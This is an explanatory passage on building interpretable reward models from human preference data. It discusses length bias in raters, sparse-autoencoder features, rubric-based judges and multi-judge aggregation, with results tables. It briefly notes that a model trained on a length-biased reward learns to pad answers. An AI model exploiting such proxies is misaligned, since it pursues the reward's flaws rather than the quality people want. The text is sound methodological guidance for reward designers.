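Length is the textual equivalent of the apple beside the laptop. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and don't care whether an answer contains examples. If the answer with more examples is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it wins

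0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

or 56% of the time. Examples seem to be worth something, although the raters respond only to length. A language model trained on this reward would learn to add examples, and to write more generally.

Movva and colleagues add the difference in word count to their linear reward as a separate term. The other weights then show which features matter when answers are similar in length. Without this term, several features that mostly reflect length appear among the preferences. This correction applies only to their analysis, so a black-box reward model trained on the same comparisons can still favour long answers.

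Correcting for length can also remove some of the reward for thoroughness, because thorough answers are usually longer. The engineer therefore needs pairs that separate the two, such as a thorough answer and an equally long one padded with repetition. If padding an answer without adding anything raises its reward, the model is rewarding length itself.

Some people do care about length, though. Someone reading on a phone may want short answers, and a personal weight on length can represent that. The engineer should check whether people keep their preference when they have time to read both answers in full. If the preference disappears, the raters were probably using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

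### Lists of written standards

A *rubric* is a list of written standards, such as "the answer follows the instructions". A language model, called a *judge*, scores an answer on each standard, and these scores are the features. The judge uses a feature's name to produce its score, so nobody has to guess the name afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

Engineers can also learn the standards from preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) have a language model suggest principles that would explain individual choices, then combine similar suggestions into a short list. They test the list by measuring how accurately a language model can use it to reproduce people's original choices. This measures coverage, which corresponds to completeness. But the language model can predict some of those choices without the list, so the engineer should subtract the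 accuracy it achieves without it.

Movva and colleagues compared these principles with their own features on five datasets, using the ten most important items from each method. They counted how many items significantly predicted people's choices:

| Method | Each list tested separately | Both lists tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 43 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Written principles | 28 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

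An item that repeats another on the same list tends to lose its significance, so the first column partly measures overlap, while the second measures coverage. Neither list is complete, because the 21 principles predict something that the ten features for their dataset miss, and the 34 features predict something that the principles miss. The principles were broader, and they missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. On one safety dataset, however, all eight significant principles stayed significant in the joint test, while only four of the eight features did.

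To decide how many standards to use, the engineer can add them one at a time and stop when accuracy on unseen choices levels off. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, provide some evidence about simplicity. Ten judges scored 2,000 answers on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. A language model then played 14 characters, including a child and a professor, and one of them, picked at random, gave each answer an overall rating. The researchers compared ways of predicting that rating from the judges' scores:

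| Prediction method | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Plain average of all ten | 50% |
| Linear regression | 54% |
| Sum of a learned curve for each judge | 58% |
| Neural network | 58% |

The neural network performs only slightly better than the sum of curves, so interactions between the qualities seem to matter little. It is less clear how much worse straight lines are than curves, because the paper describes a linear regression that only rescales the plain average or the best judge's score. A regression with a separate weight for each judge might do better.

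Some of the unexplained 42% comes from disagreements among the characters rather than from missing standards, because the program didn't know which character had rated each answer. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged the 14 ratings, the sum of curves explained 70% of the variation. Models trained on one character at a time explained 69% for the student but only 44% for the child. The researchers think the child's ratings may be less consistent. The list of standards may also lack something the child cares about, such as whether the answer is fun to read. Having the model rate the same answers again would help separate these explanations.

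To find standards that could be removed, the researchers ranked the judges by statistical significance. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth came last. But honesty overlaps with truthfulness, which came near the top, so it may rank low only because another judge covers it. Harmlessness may rank low because few of the prompts were likely to elicit harmful answers. An engineer who dropped it could end up with a reward that doesn't penalize dangerous instructions. Before removing a standard, the engineer should test it on prompts where it ought to matter.

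A readable rubric can still give unstable scores. Sprejer and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in wording can alter a judge's scores substantially. When they simulated judges that had become too harsh or too generous, the plain average explained up to 40% less of the variation, while the learned combinations were much less affected. To check a real rubric, the engineer can reword each standard without changing its meaning and score the same answers again. If the new wording changes which answers score well, people can't tell from the written standard what the feature measures.
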